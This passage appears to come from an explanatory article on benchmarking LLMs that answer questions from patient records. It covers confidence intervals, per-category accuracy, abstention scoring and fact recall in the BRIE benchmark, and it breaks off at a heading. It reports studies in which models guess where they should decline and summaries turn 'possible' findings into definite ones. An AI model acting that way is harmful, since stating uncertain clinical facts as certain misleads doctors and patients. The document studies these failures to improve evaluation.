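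F1 also doesn't reflect the confidence expressed in an answer. An LLM may write that a patient "possibly had a GI bleed in 2019", which would prompt a careful doctor to check the old letter. To calculate F1, the scorer has to turn that answer into a yes or a no, so a hesitant mistake lowers the score as much as a confident one.

Finally, F1 doesn't show whether two systems fail on the same patients, which requires a patient-by-patient comparison. If the 10 patients A misses are all among the 28 B misses, running both systems finds no more bleeds than running A alone. If the two groups don't overlap, the systems together find all 100 bleeds, with at most 34 false alarms.

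### Confidence intervals

Another 1,000 patients from the same hospital would give system A a slightly different F1. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Standard formulas exist for precision and recall, which are simple proportions. For F1, researchers often use the bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 patients at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
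2. Calculate F1 for this new sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times (Draper and colleagues used 5,000 samples).
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the interval.

For system A, the interval runs from roughly 0.76 to 0.87. Its width depends mainly on the 130 patients who had a bleed or a false alarm, because the 870 true negatives do not enter the formula. A large test set can therefore still produce a wide interval. The Mayo method that used notes or codes was tested on 30,757 patient-months, but only 34 of them contained a bleed, so its recall of 0.824 had an interval of 0.665 to 0.917.

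The draws should select patients, keeping each patient's notes and mentions together. Mentions from one patient are not independent, especially when clinicians copy text forward. Suppose 100 patients each have ten copies of the same sentence about a bleed, and a program reads 90% of the sentences correctly. Treating the 1,000 mentions as independent gives an interval of about ±2 percentage points. But the program will probably read all ten copies the same way, so there are effectively only 100 observations, and the interval should be about ±6 points.

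Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated tests with 50 to 200 groups of related observations, such as repeated measurements from one patient. When all the observations in a group were very similar, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping often contained the true score only 20% to 40% of the time. When observations further apart were less similar, these intervals contained it 74% to 93% of the time. Intervals that accounted for the grouping contained it close to 95% of the time in both settings, though they were a little too narrow with only 50 groups.

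Hong and colleagues also give an example with real data, from phone sensors rather than notes. A model had to recognize the activities of 25 people, such as walking or sitting, with a macro F1 above 0.755. It scored 0.774. Treating every observation as independent gave a standard error of 0.004, and the model passed easily. Grouping the observations by person raised the standard error to 0.020, which left too little evidence that the model met the requirement.

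The size of the correction varies by test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error on one test and raised it by 10% on another. A benchmark with many questions about each patient's record has the same structure.

To compare two systems on the same patients, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. Miller points out that the same items tend to be hard for different systems, so part of the random variation cancels out. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* calculates this interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole documents and scores both models on each sample. Its best LLM, Gemma-3-27B, beat UTH-BERT by 0.079 in relaxed F1, with an interval from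 0.055 to 0.114, so chance in the choice of documents probably doesn't explain the lead.

### How many records a test needs

Designers can also work backwards from the interval they want. If they expect a recall of p and want to know it to within w either side, they need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

patients who have the condition. For a recall of 0.80, give or take 0.05, that is 246.

Canales, Menke and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems*, turned this kind of calculation into a free tool called SLiCE. The user enters the confidence level, the interval width, the expected precision and recall, and how often the condition appears in the records. Their example is a program that identifies asthma, which appeared in 48.5% of the records at the participating Spanish hospitals. For an expected precision of 85% and recall of 80%,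 SLiCE calculated a sample of 519 records, 249 with asthma and 270 without. Canales and colleagues describe the interval as 5% wide, but these sample sizes correspond to 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

The program did better than expected, with a recall of 0.96 and an interval of 0.94 to 0.98. But the sample size had been chosen for asthma alone. For omalizumab, a drug for severe asthma with only 27 mentions, recall was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.58 to 0.91. The results also show why a published F1 is worth recalculating. For one inhaler, the reported precision is 0.98, the recall 0.53 and the F1 0.96, but the formula gives an F1 of 0.69.

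Such tests require reading more records when the condition is rare. To collect 249 patients with a major bleed, a team would have to read about 2,490 randomly chosen records if 10% of patients had had one, and about 24,900 if 1% had. Canales and colleagues suggest sampling from a department where the condition is more common. That reduces the work, but the precision and F1 then apply to that department, because both depend on how common the condition is. This is also why system A scored differently at the clinic with few bleeds.

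Showing that a system beats a target can take even more data. In a simulation by Hong and colleagues, a model with a true F1 of about 0.82 needed 7,100 observations, 100 from each of 71 groups, for an 80% chance of showing that its F1 was above 0.80. Halving the margin over the target would roughly quadruple that number.

A different calculation applies when a test finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

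Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, asked five systems 26 questions about a German guideline on hip replacement. Three orthopedic surgeons found no major factual errors in the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. By the rule of three, each of these models could still make such errors in up to about 11% of answers. Alalman and colleagues give 13.2% because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% rather than 5% beyond the upper limit. The other two systems made one and two major errors, too few to show that they were less safe. The models are now old and the questions involved no patient records, but the arithmetic is the same for any test of this size. To show that a program misses a major bleed in fewer than 1% of the patients who have had one, a hospital would need to test it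 on about 300 such patients with no misses.

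## Breaking an average score down by type of question

A decision about an anticoagulant depends on several facts, so a benchmark for it needs several questions about each patient. A program may answer some of them almost perfectly and others badly, and a single average doesn't show the difference. Hospital registries are a good source of data for measuring this difference, because trained staff already use the record to answer hundreds of fixed questions about each patient.

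### The cardiac registry study

Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested LLMs on questions from two American heart registries. At each of two academic hospitals, two certified abstractors answered every question independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreed answers were the reference labels.

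A pilot at the first hospital, with 168 questions and only three patients, examined where in the record the answers were. For a typical question about medical history or risk factors, the LLM found 89 sources that might contain the answer, but it could answer from only 42% of them. The abstractors used these results to choose a set of documents for each group of questions. For example, the LLM would read only discharge summaries to find out where a patient went after leaving the hospital.

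The main test took place at the second hospital, which used a different record system and registry. It had 232 questions about 25 patients, but some questions did not apply to every patient, so there were 4,214 answers in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. Both models were prompted to answer when confident and decline otherwise.

The abstractors agreed with each other on about 98% of the answers before any discussion. The models' accuracy was 89.6% when every answer counted equally and 84.0% when every question did. Matheson and colleagues also broke the results down into six categories, for the 157 questions with at least 20 answers:

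| Category | Questions | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | 62 | Did the patient go home on this drug? | 96.1% |
| Condition present or absent | 41 | Does the patient have diabetes? | 94.9% |
| Administrative | 18 | Date of birth | 93.7% |
| Laboratory value or measurement | 10 | Creatinine before the procedure | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | Why did the patient need the procedure? | 76.6% |
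| Event timing | 4 | When did the patient arrive? | 62.0% |

Even within a category, an average can hide differences between conditions. Several of the yes-or-no conditions in the second row also count toward the stroke-risk score. Among the 25 patients, the models made no mistakes on hypertension or diabetes, two on heart failure, and three on cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes and TIAs. They made eight on previous heart attacks, which the stroke-risk score counts as disease of the arteries.

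### Why the two averages differ

Every patient has a date of birth, but many registry questions apply only to patients who had a particular treatment or complication. The rarer questions were also harder. Their accuracy is not in the paper, but it follows from the figures that are:

| Questions | Number | Answers | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With at least 20 answers each | 157 | about 3,850 | 91.5% |
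| With fewer than 20 answers each | 75 | about 360 | about 68% |

average over answers = (3,850 × 0.915 + 360 × 0.68) / 4,210 ≈ 0.895

average over questions = (157 × 0.915 + 75 × 0.68) / 232 ≈ 0.84

The rarer questions make up a third of the list but less than a tenth of the answers, so they barely affect the first average. One extra percentage point on the common questions (about 39 more correct answers) would raise it slightly more than ten extra points on the rare ones (36). The category table omits all 75 rarer questions, which include many of the hardest.

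Both averages are useful, like the micro and macro averages of F1. The average over answers estimates how many answers a hospital would have to correct, while the average over questions estimates how well the software performs across the whole list of questions.

### How far the registry results can be trusted

With 25 patients, the result for any one question is imprecise. For cerebrovascular disease, 22 correct answers out of 25 give a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 96%.

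The figure for event timing is even less reliable because it averages only four questions, with accuracies of 20%, 60%, 80% and 88%. Without the question about arrival time, the average would be 76%, about the same as for clinical interpretation. Matheson and colleagues describe a steady fall in accuracy as questions become more ambiguous. Their data support a large gap between the last two categories and the other four, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

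The 96.1% for medication and event flags is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Some of these questions are about rare complications, such as a stroke after the procedure, and a program that always answered no would get nearly all of those right.

The human comparison is also incomplete, because Matheson and colleagues did not record the abstractors' agreement by category. The abstractors may also have disagreed about the hard questions, in which case some of the models' "errors" would be defensible answers. But they disagreed on only 2% of answers overall, or about 84. Even if all of these concerned interpretation or timing, the abstractors would have disagreed on about 13% of the answers in those two categories, while the models got about 26% wrong. Ambiguity could therefore account for at most about half of the models' errors there.

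Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the abstraction company that conducted the study, and the other two advise it. Carta's abstractors produced the labels. A result that favors trained abstractors over an LLM working alone is convenient for Carta, so it would help if an independent team repeated the test.

### Human and model errors

People and models may also make different kinds of mistakes. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) compared them at filling in 185 fields for each of 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. A clinical research assistant got 98.4% of the fields right, and the best of three small models that ran on the team's own computer got 86.0%. On average, the assistant got about three fields wrong per report and the model about 26.

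The model did best on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%). It did worse on free text (80.0%) and on fields with a fixed list of options (77.3%), where it had to interpret negation or match a doctor's wording to the right option. The human assistant rarely misunderstood the medical content. A typical mistake was to read the three dimensions of a nodule correctly but enter them in one field instead of three.

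Li and colleagues conclude that software should check dates and numbers against simple rules while people review the fields that need interpretation. Their conclusion is plausible, but the paper gives no human accuracy by type of field, so it does not show that the model beat the assistant on any type. The model's figures are also inconsistent, because most fields have a fixed list of options and the four accuracies should therefore average about 78%, not 86%.

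Dates were the easiest fields in the ultrasound reports, but questions about arrival and discharge times were among the hardest in the registry. This is probably because an ultrasound report contains one examination date, while the triage note, the ambulance handover and the nursing record can each give a different arrival time. For the man with the old letter, "When was the TIA?" is easy once the program has found the letter, but it would be much harder if three later letters gave three different years. Grouping questions by what the reader has to do is therefore more useful than grouping them by the format of the answer.

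### Choosing the groups before the test

An anticoagulant benchmark should at least report each question separately, since a program that finds every case of diabetes but misses a third of major bleeds would still have a good average. Designers could also divide the results by difficulty, into questions about facts that one note states plainly, questions about facts on which notes conflict, and questions that require clinical judgment. They should not define the hard questions as the ones that models got wrong, because accuracy on those would then be low by definition.

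Results by note type could show that a program reads discharge summaries well but fails on old clinic letters. Results by patient group could show that it misses more in the long records of older people, or in notes about patients who needed an interpreter. The spread between individual documents is also worth checking. In the endometriosis study, the best model scored below 65% on a few reports, mostly ones with unusual formatting or many negated findings. A reviewer who expected 86% might not check those reports closely enough.

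Designers should choose the groups before they see any results. If a program is equally accurate in 20 groups of patients and researchers test each group separately at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Researchers who choose groups afterwards can also merge a weak category into a strong one, even without meaning to. In the registry study, the abstractors assigned the categories before they reviewed any output, and a second reviewer who classified a random tenth of the questions agreed on 92% of them. Groups chosen later are still worth exploring, but only as ideas for the next test.

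### Declining to answer

The models in the registry study were instructed to say when they could not find a fact, but they rarely did. They declined to answer 43 times in 4,214 (1%) and gave roughly 400 wrong answers. The share they declined rose only from 0.2% on medication and event flags to 4.9% on event timing. When asked why the patient had come to the catheterization laboratory, they answered for all 25 patients and were correct for three.

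Other tests have also found that models seldom abstain. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and added "I abstain" as a choice. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the question was hidden. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit option to abstain helped much more than a larger model or more elaborate prompting.

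Both tests used exam-style questions. For patient records, designers can include questions that the record does not answer, such as the date of a TIA when the notes say only "previous TIA". *M3* describes such a test, with 100 questions that a database of hospital records could not answer. A small open model correctly declined to answer 69. In 15 cases it answered from general knowledge, and in 12 it retrieved real data but presented them as something else. The last kind of error would be especially hard for a doctor to notice, because the numbers come from the database.

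Declining to answer can also mean different things. If the notes say "PMH nil" and nobody has looked at older letters, it is useful for the model to ask for them, but if the letters conflict, it should defer to a doctor. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three recent models choose among these two actions and giving a diagnosis. They tested the models on 50 synthetic patients, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 cases. When given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 still asked for more information in half of the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%. A score that counted asking and deferring as the same response would miss much of this difference.

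### A scoring rule that does not reward guessing

The usual scoring rule rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a program with a 30% chance of correctly naming the year a patient had a bleed scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that developers select and tune models by such scores, and so end up with models that guess. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know".

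The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L. A program whose answer has a probability p of being right expects

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make a program answer only when it is more than t sure, designers therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions about the date of a patient's last major bleed:

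| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 76 |
| Wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Declined | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 60 | 72 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 20 | 64 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −100 | 40 |

System C has higher accuracy than System D because it guesses right four more times, but it also gives 16 more wrong dates. If each wrong answer loses more than a quarter of a point, D scores higher. In the registry study, with a penalty of 1 point, answers to the question about the reason for the procedure would have scored 3 − 22 = −19, while a model that declined to answer every time would have scored 0.

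Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the prompt so that the model can take it into account. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 general-knowledge questions, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

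The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the harm that answer could do, so a missed bleed may deserve a different penalty from a false alarm. A program can also avoid every penalty by declining every question, which gives it a score of zero but makes it useless. Benchmarks should therefore report the share of questions answered and the share answered wrongly alongside the score, as Yang and Wu do.

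Developers can also make a program decline to answer when its confidence falls below a set threshold. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* describes this for cancer pathology reports, where state registries wanted an error rate below 3%. The team used a validation set to find the lowest threshold at which at least 97% of the remaining answers were correct, then discarded answers below that threshold in the final test. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, the researchers estimated an LLM's confidence from how consistent its answers were. Accuracy rose as the LLM deferred more cases, but the estimate was a poor guide to how often it was right. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of such estimates varies with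 the medical specialty and the type of question, so a threshold that works for questions about diabetes may not work for questions about the date of a bleed.

### What happens to "possible"

Doctors often record uncertainty in their notes, and a program can drop it even when its own confidence is high. If a program summarizes "possible GI bleed" as "GI bleed", a doctor might withhold an anticoagulant because of a bleed that never happened.

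Du, Lu and Qu built a benchmark to measure this in *Possible or Definite?* (2026). It has 1,200 documents, 200 each of six types: assessments, accounts of the hospital stay, discharge diagnoses, radiology findings, radiology impressions and pathology reports. A rule-based program found 9,184 phrases in which a cue such as "no", "likely", "possible", "unclear" or "rule out" applied to a diagnosis or finding, and sorted them into five levels of certainty. The team avoided using an LLM so that the labels would not share the tested models' errors. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the phrases and judged 82% correct.

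Three LLMs from 2025 then summarized each document for a colleague and rewrote it for the patient. The ranges cover the three models:

| | Summary for a colleague | Rewrite for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Finding still mentioned | 50–55% | 33–48% |
| Of those, same level of certainty | 43–46% | 34–39% |
| Of those, stated as definite | 38–42% | 43–45% |
| Same level, when told to keep uncertainty | 56–63% | 43–48% |
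| Stated as definite, when told to keep uncertainty | 24–29% | 34–40% |

When the models changed the level of certainty, they nearly always made the finding definite. Telling them to preserve uncertainty helped, especially in summaries, but at least a quarter of the findings they kept in summaries still lost the wording that marked them as uncertain.

These rates combine all five levels, including findings that the doctor had ruled out, so they do not show how often "possible" became definite. The errors in the labels also affect the rates. Automatic matching may have missed some plain-language hedges, such as "we are not sure yet", which would exaggerate the loss in the patients' versions.

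In a separate test that did report results by level of certainty, Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short excerpts and asked it to classify the certainty of each finding. Its F1 was 0.95 for absent findings, 0.72 for "probable" ones and 0.67 for "possible" ones, the lowest score of the five levels. Its overall accuracy was 78%, but it preserved the certainty of only 46% of findings in ordinary summaries. The two tests used different samples, but the gap suggests that the model often recognizes a hedge when asked about it and still drops it when writing a summary. A benchmark that only asks models to classify phrases such as "possible GI bleed" would miss that failure, so it should also check whether their summaries preserve the uncertainty.

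## Scoring free-text answers drawn from long records

Question answering on notes used to mean copying out the passage that contained the answer, as *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (2023) describes. F1 suits that task because it measures the overlap between the copied words and the words annotators marked. It stops working once an LLM answers in its own sentences. Suppose a doctor asks whether a man with new atrial fibrillation has ever had a stroke or TIA. A good answer would be "Yes, a TIA in February 2017. He took clopidogrel but stopped because of a rash." No passage in his record matches this answer. Even the month has to be worked out from a March 2017 letter that describes weakness "last month".

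In a long record, dozens of notes may repeat the same fact, so there is no single correct passage to mark, and one answer may combine facts from several hospital stays. Researchers therefore need a method other than passage matching to compare the answer with a reference answer.

### Counting shared words

The simplest scoring method counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU measures how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference's wording the answer contains. If the reference is "He had a TIA in 2017", the false answer "He had no TIA in 2017" shares five of its six words, while the correct answer "Transient ischemic attack nine years ago" shares none. Newer measures handle such rewording better. BERTScore uses a language model to match words by meaning, and MEDCON matches medical concepts,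 but MEDCON would still match the TIA in both the true and the false answer.

ArchEHR-QA, a series of shared tasks on answering patients' questions from hospital notes, averages six such measures. Each case pairs a question from a health forum with an excerpt from a discharge summary, and the program writes an answer of up to 75 words, citing the sentences it used. The excerpts average only 26 sentences, so the task requires very little searching. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) included a simple program that copied the note sentences most similar to the question. When the reference text was the essential note sentences plus the question, copying scored 45.0 out of 100 and the best LLM set-up scored 33.4. Against answers written by clinicians, copying scored 30.3 and the best LLM set-up scored 33.8. They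 call the first result an artifact of word overlap.

The choice of reference also changed the ranking in the 2025 shared task described in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025). The organizers first compared the answers with note text, and the team DMIS Lab ranked first of 24, with an answer score of 48.8. The organizers then switched to clinicians' answers as the reference and corrected the labels that marked which sentences mattered. DMIS Lab's answer score fell to 15.4 and its overall rank to 19th. The corrected labels explain little of this, because its F1 for citing the right sentences fell only from 58.6 to 52.8. Nobody rated the answers by hand, so the results don't show which ranking clinicians would have agreed with.

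*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best answer score that year was 36.3. The team that achieved it came 12th at finding the relevant sentences. Such a score is of little use to a hospital because it doesn't show how many answers failed to mention a bleed.

### Fact recall and fact precision

A more informative method splits both texts into single facts and checks which ones match. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, use it for BRIE, a Stanford benchmark of questions about long records:

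fact recall = reference facts that the answer covers / all reference facts

fact precision = answer facts that the reference covers / all facts in the answer

A program answers the question "What bleeding has she had?" about an invented patient: "She had a gastrointestinal bleed in 2019 while taking warfarin and received a transfusion. A colonoscopy in 2021 was normal. She has occasional nosebleeds, and her hemoglobin was normal last month."

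| Fact | In the reference | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal bleed in 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Taking warfarin at the time | Yes | Yes |
| Received a transfusion | Yes | Yes |
| Subdural hematoma in 2024 | Yes | No |
| The hematoma followed a fall | Yes | No |
| Normal colonoscopy in 2021 | No | Yes |
| Occasional nosebleeds | No | Yes |
| Normal hemoglobin last month | No | Yes |

The answer covers three of the five reference facts, so recall is 0.60. Three of its six facts are in the reference, so precision is 0.50. The low precision does no harm here because the three extra facts are true and take a few seconds to read. Omitting the hematoma could do a lot of harm, since a doctor deciding on an anticoagulant needs to know about a bleed inside the skull.

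Neither number reflects that difference. An answer that included the hematoma and the fall but left out the warfarin and the transfusion would also have a recall of 0.60. Precision would still be 0.50 if the program had made up the nosebleeds, so researchers have to check the extra facts against the record separately. Cahoon and colleagues leave weighting facts by clinical importance to future work.

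### Clinicians and LLM judges

Someone still has to decide whether an answer covers a fact. Clinicians are the obvious choice, but checking every answer would take them too long. Cahoon and colleagues had 38 combinations of model and search method to test on 508 questions, which makes 19,304 answers, or about 1,600 hours of work at five minutes each. Asking clinicians for an overall rating is quicker, but a clinician who hasn't read the record can't notice that an answer omits the hematoma.

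Researchers often use an LLM to score free-text answers, and many of them check its judgments poorly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 13 used no human experts to validate the judge and 21 used one to four. Measured agreement also depends on how the judge is compared with the experts. In 13 studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews, judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time. But one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time agreed with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

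A proper validation compares the LLM judge with at least two people who scored the same answers independently, and uses their agreement with each other as the baseline. *MedHELM* (2025) describes such a design with 20 clinicians. The comparison also has to cover each criterion separately. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of five LLM judges where even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

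For BRIE, the judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The team adjusted its instructions on ten answers and then tested it on 50 others that two clinical informatics annotators had also judged. Two physicians separately compared 50 pairs of answers. The figures are kappas:

| What they judged | Judge and first person | Judge and second person | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fact covered (recall) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
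| Answer fact covered (precision) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Which answer is more complete | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Which answer is more relevant | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Which answer is more concise | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other on both kinds of fact. However, agreement was clearly lower for recall, and BRIE's main finding depends on recall. The physicians often disagreed about completeness and relevance, which is also a reason to prefer counting facts to asking which answer is better.

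Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Suppose a system's answers cover 800 of 1,000 reference facts, a true recall of 0.80. A strict judge overlooks 110 of these and wrongly credits 50 of the other 200, for a measured recall of 0.74. A lenient judge overlooks 30 and wrongly credits 100, for a measured recall of 0.87. Their kappas against the truth are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.53. Researchers should therefore also compare the average recall based on the judge's ratings with the average based on human ratings.

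BRIE's judge had some lenient rules. For example, if an answer mentioned a hospital visit, the judge counted the drugs and fluids given during that visit as covered. The answer "She was in hospital with a bleed in 2019" could therefore earn credit for treatments it never mentioned.

### How the Stanford team built BRIE

BRIE imitates a doctor who is admitting a patient and has to learn the history quickly. The team drew patients at random from Stanford's de-identified records, but only adults with at least 100 notes before their latest admission note. It then built the questions in four steps:

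1. Gemini 2.5 Pro split the earlier notes into single dated facts and removed the repeats.
2. The same model read these facts together with the admission note and wrote 15 questions per patient. The admission note showed what mattered at that visit, but every answer had to rest on the earlier facts alone.
3. The model picked the ten best questions for each patient.
4. Two of fifteen physicians reviewed each question, answer and list of supporting facts, with the full chart available.

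This produced 675 fully reviewed questions about 68 patients, who had 63,878 notes in total and a median of 400 per patient. The physicians judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant and 90% of the answers complete. The team kept 508 questions, of which 276 concern a single event and 232 require combining facts from different times. The median answer has five supporting facts.

Only one of the two reviewers had to accept a reference answer for it to be kept. Both accepted the answers to 308 questions, but for the rest, about four in ten, one reviewer found something missing, irrelevant or wrong. Cahoon and colleagues examined 50 of these disagreements and attributed most of them to how much detail each physician wanted.

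### What the models left out

The team tested nine models in mid-2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. It tested each model with four methods of selecting notes. Two methods supplied the most recent notes, one up to the model's own limit and the other up to 180,000 tokens. The other two searched the whole record for the 50 passages that best matched the question, one by keywords and the other by meaning. Only the two Claude models used a fifth method, in which the model ran its own searches.

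| Model | Recall, recent notes up to the model's limit | Recall, keyword search | Recall, search by meaning | Precision, recent notes up to the model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
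| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The paper's text and full tables give different ranges for recall and precision. In the text, recall ranges from 0.28 to 0.78 and precision from 0.17 to 0.63. In the tables, which are the source of the figures above, recall ranges from 0.43 to 0.80 and precision from 0.35 to 0.64. The best combination left out roughly a quarter of the reference facts according to the text, while the table implies a fifth. Either way, a doctor who relied on the best system would miss a good deal of what the reference answers contain.

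The models invented facts much less often than they omitted them. For 50 questions, the team checked the facts that were in the models' answers but not in the reference, and found support in the record for 99.2% of them. Low precision therefore came mostly from long answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall and one of the lowest precisions because its answers included more than the reference did. Omissions are also harder to catch, since a doctor can check a suspicious statement by opening the note it came from, but nothing in the answer shows that a fact is missing.

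The 99.2% figure also has a weakness, because an LLM checked the facts and accepted any that at least one note supported. For the man with the old letter, "no past medical history" would pass because two notes contain "PMH nil". Some answers in the study were misleading even though their parts came from the record. When asked about a patient's latest urinary infection, one model mixed up separate hospital stays and left out the bacterium that caused the infection.

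Recall fell when the answer was spread over several visits. With the most recent notes as input, recall was 0.12 lower for questions that combined facts than for questions about one event. The gap was 0.20 when the model ran its own searches, but it could search only by keyword, so this result is weak evidence about better-equipped agents.

For 63 questions, some of the evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back in the record. Set-ups that read only the latest notes had lower recall on these questions than on the others, by 0.25 when the input stopped at 180,000 tokens and by 0.16 when it filled the model's limit. The other set-ups showed no significant drop. In one case, GPT-5.4 could not answer a question about how doctors had planned to manage a patient's first atrial fibrillation, because the note was too old to fit in the input. Searching the record by meaning avoids this problem and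 would also have cut the cost of running the benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 by about 86%.

### More than one correct answer

Some measured omissions come from disagreement about what the question covers. "What bleeding has she had?" could mean every bleed on record, only the serious ones, or only the latest. An answer that describes only the latest bleed is reasonable, but it loses recall if the reference answer lists them all.

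To measure how alternative interpretations affect scores, the team had an LLM write other interpretations of 100 questions, each with its own answer. Four more physicians reviewed them and found at least one valid alternative for 87 questions, with an average of about three. Scoring each response against the reference answer that matched it best raised recall by 0.12 and precision by 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 still ranked first, but one set-up of Kimi K2.6 rose from tenth to fourth.

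So a single reference does underrate the models, but the gain from using several is an upper limit on how much. Taking the best of several scores raises the result even if the program selects facts without regard to the question's scope. A program with a 70% chance of mentioning each fact would average 0.70 against one reference with five facts and 0.89 against the best of four such references with no facts in common. Real alternatives share many facts, so this effect must be smaller in BRIE. The size of the gain is also less certain than its direction, because the paper describes the 0.12 as a 31% improvement, which would imply a starting recall of about 0.38, lower than any value in its full table.

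Narrower questions, such as "List every bleed that needed a transfusion or a hospital stay, with dates", avoid some of the problem, but doctors in a hurry don't usually phrase questions that way.

### New questions from later admissions

Because a program writes BRIE's questions, the team can produce a new set at any time, which keeps the benchmark current and guards against models having seen the answers in training. The team tried this with 100 patients admitted in 2026, at least two years after most of the original patients, and generated 1,000 new questions without clinician review. Qwen 3.5 27B, the only model tested on them, had a recall of 0.70, compared with 0.73 on the original set. Questions that combined facts or needed old notes were again harder.

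Cahoon and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that physicians need to validate the generator only once. The same model also had a recall of 0.73 on all 675 original questions, including the 167 that the team had thrown out after review. If a quarter of the questions can be unfit without changing the score, a stable score can't show that new questions are good. Physicians should review a random sample of each new set, especially at another hospital, where nobody has yet tried the generator.

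Using an LLM to write the questions has other drawbacks. The reviewers found the wording realistic in only 73% of cases. Every answer also had to rest on facts that Gemini had extracted, so BRIE is a poor test of whether a model responds correctly when the record doesn't contain the answer. Any fact that Gemini missed would be absent from the reference answer unless a reviewer noticed, and the same risk arises when an LLM marks notes before annotators see them.

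Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reference answers and was also one of the nine models tested, and another Gemini model judged the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision, perhaps because it writes concisely or because its answers resemble the references it wrote. It didn't have the highest recall, so any advantage was limited.

### Multiple choice instead of free text

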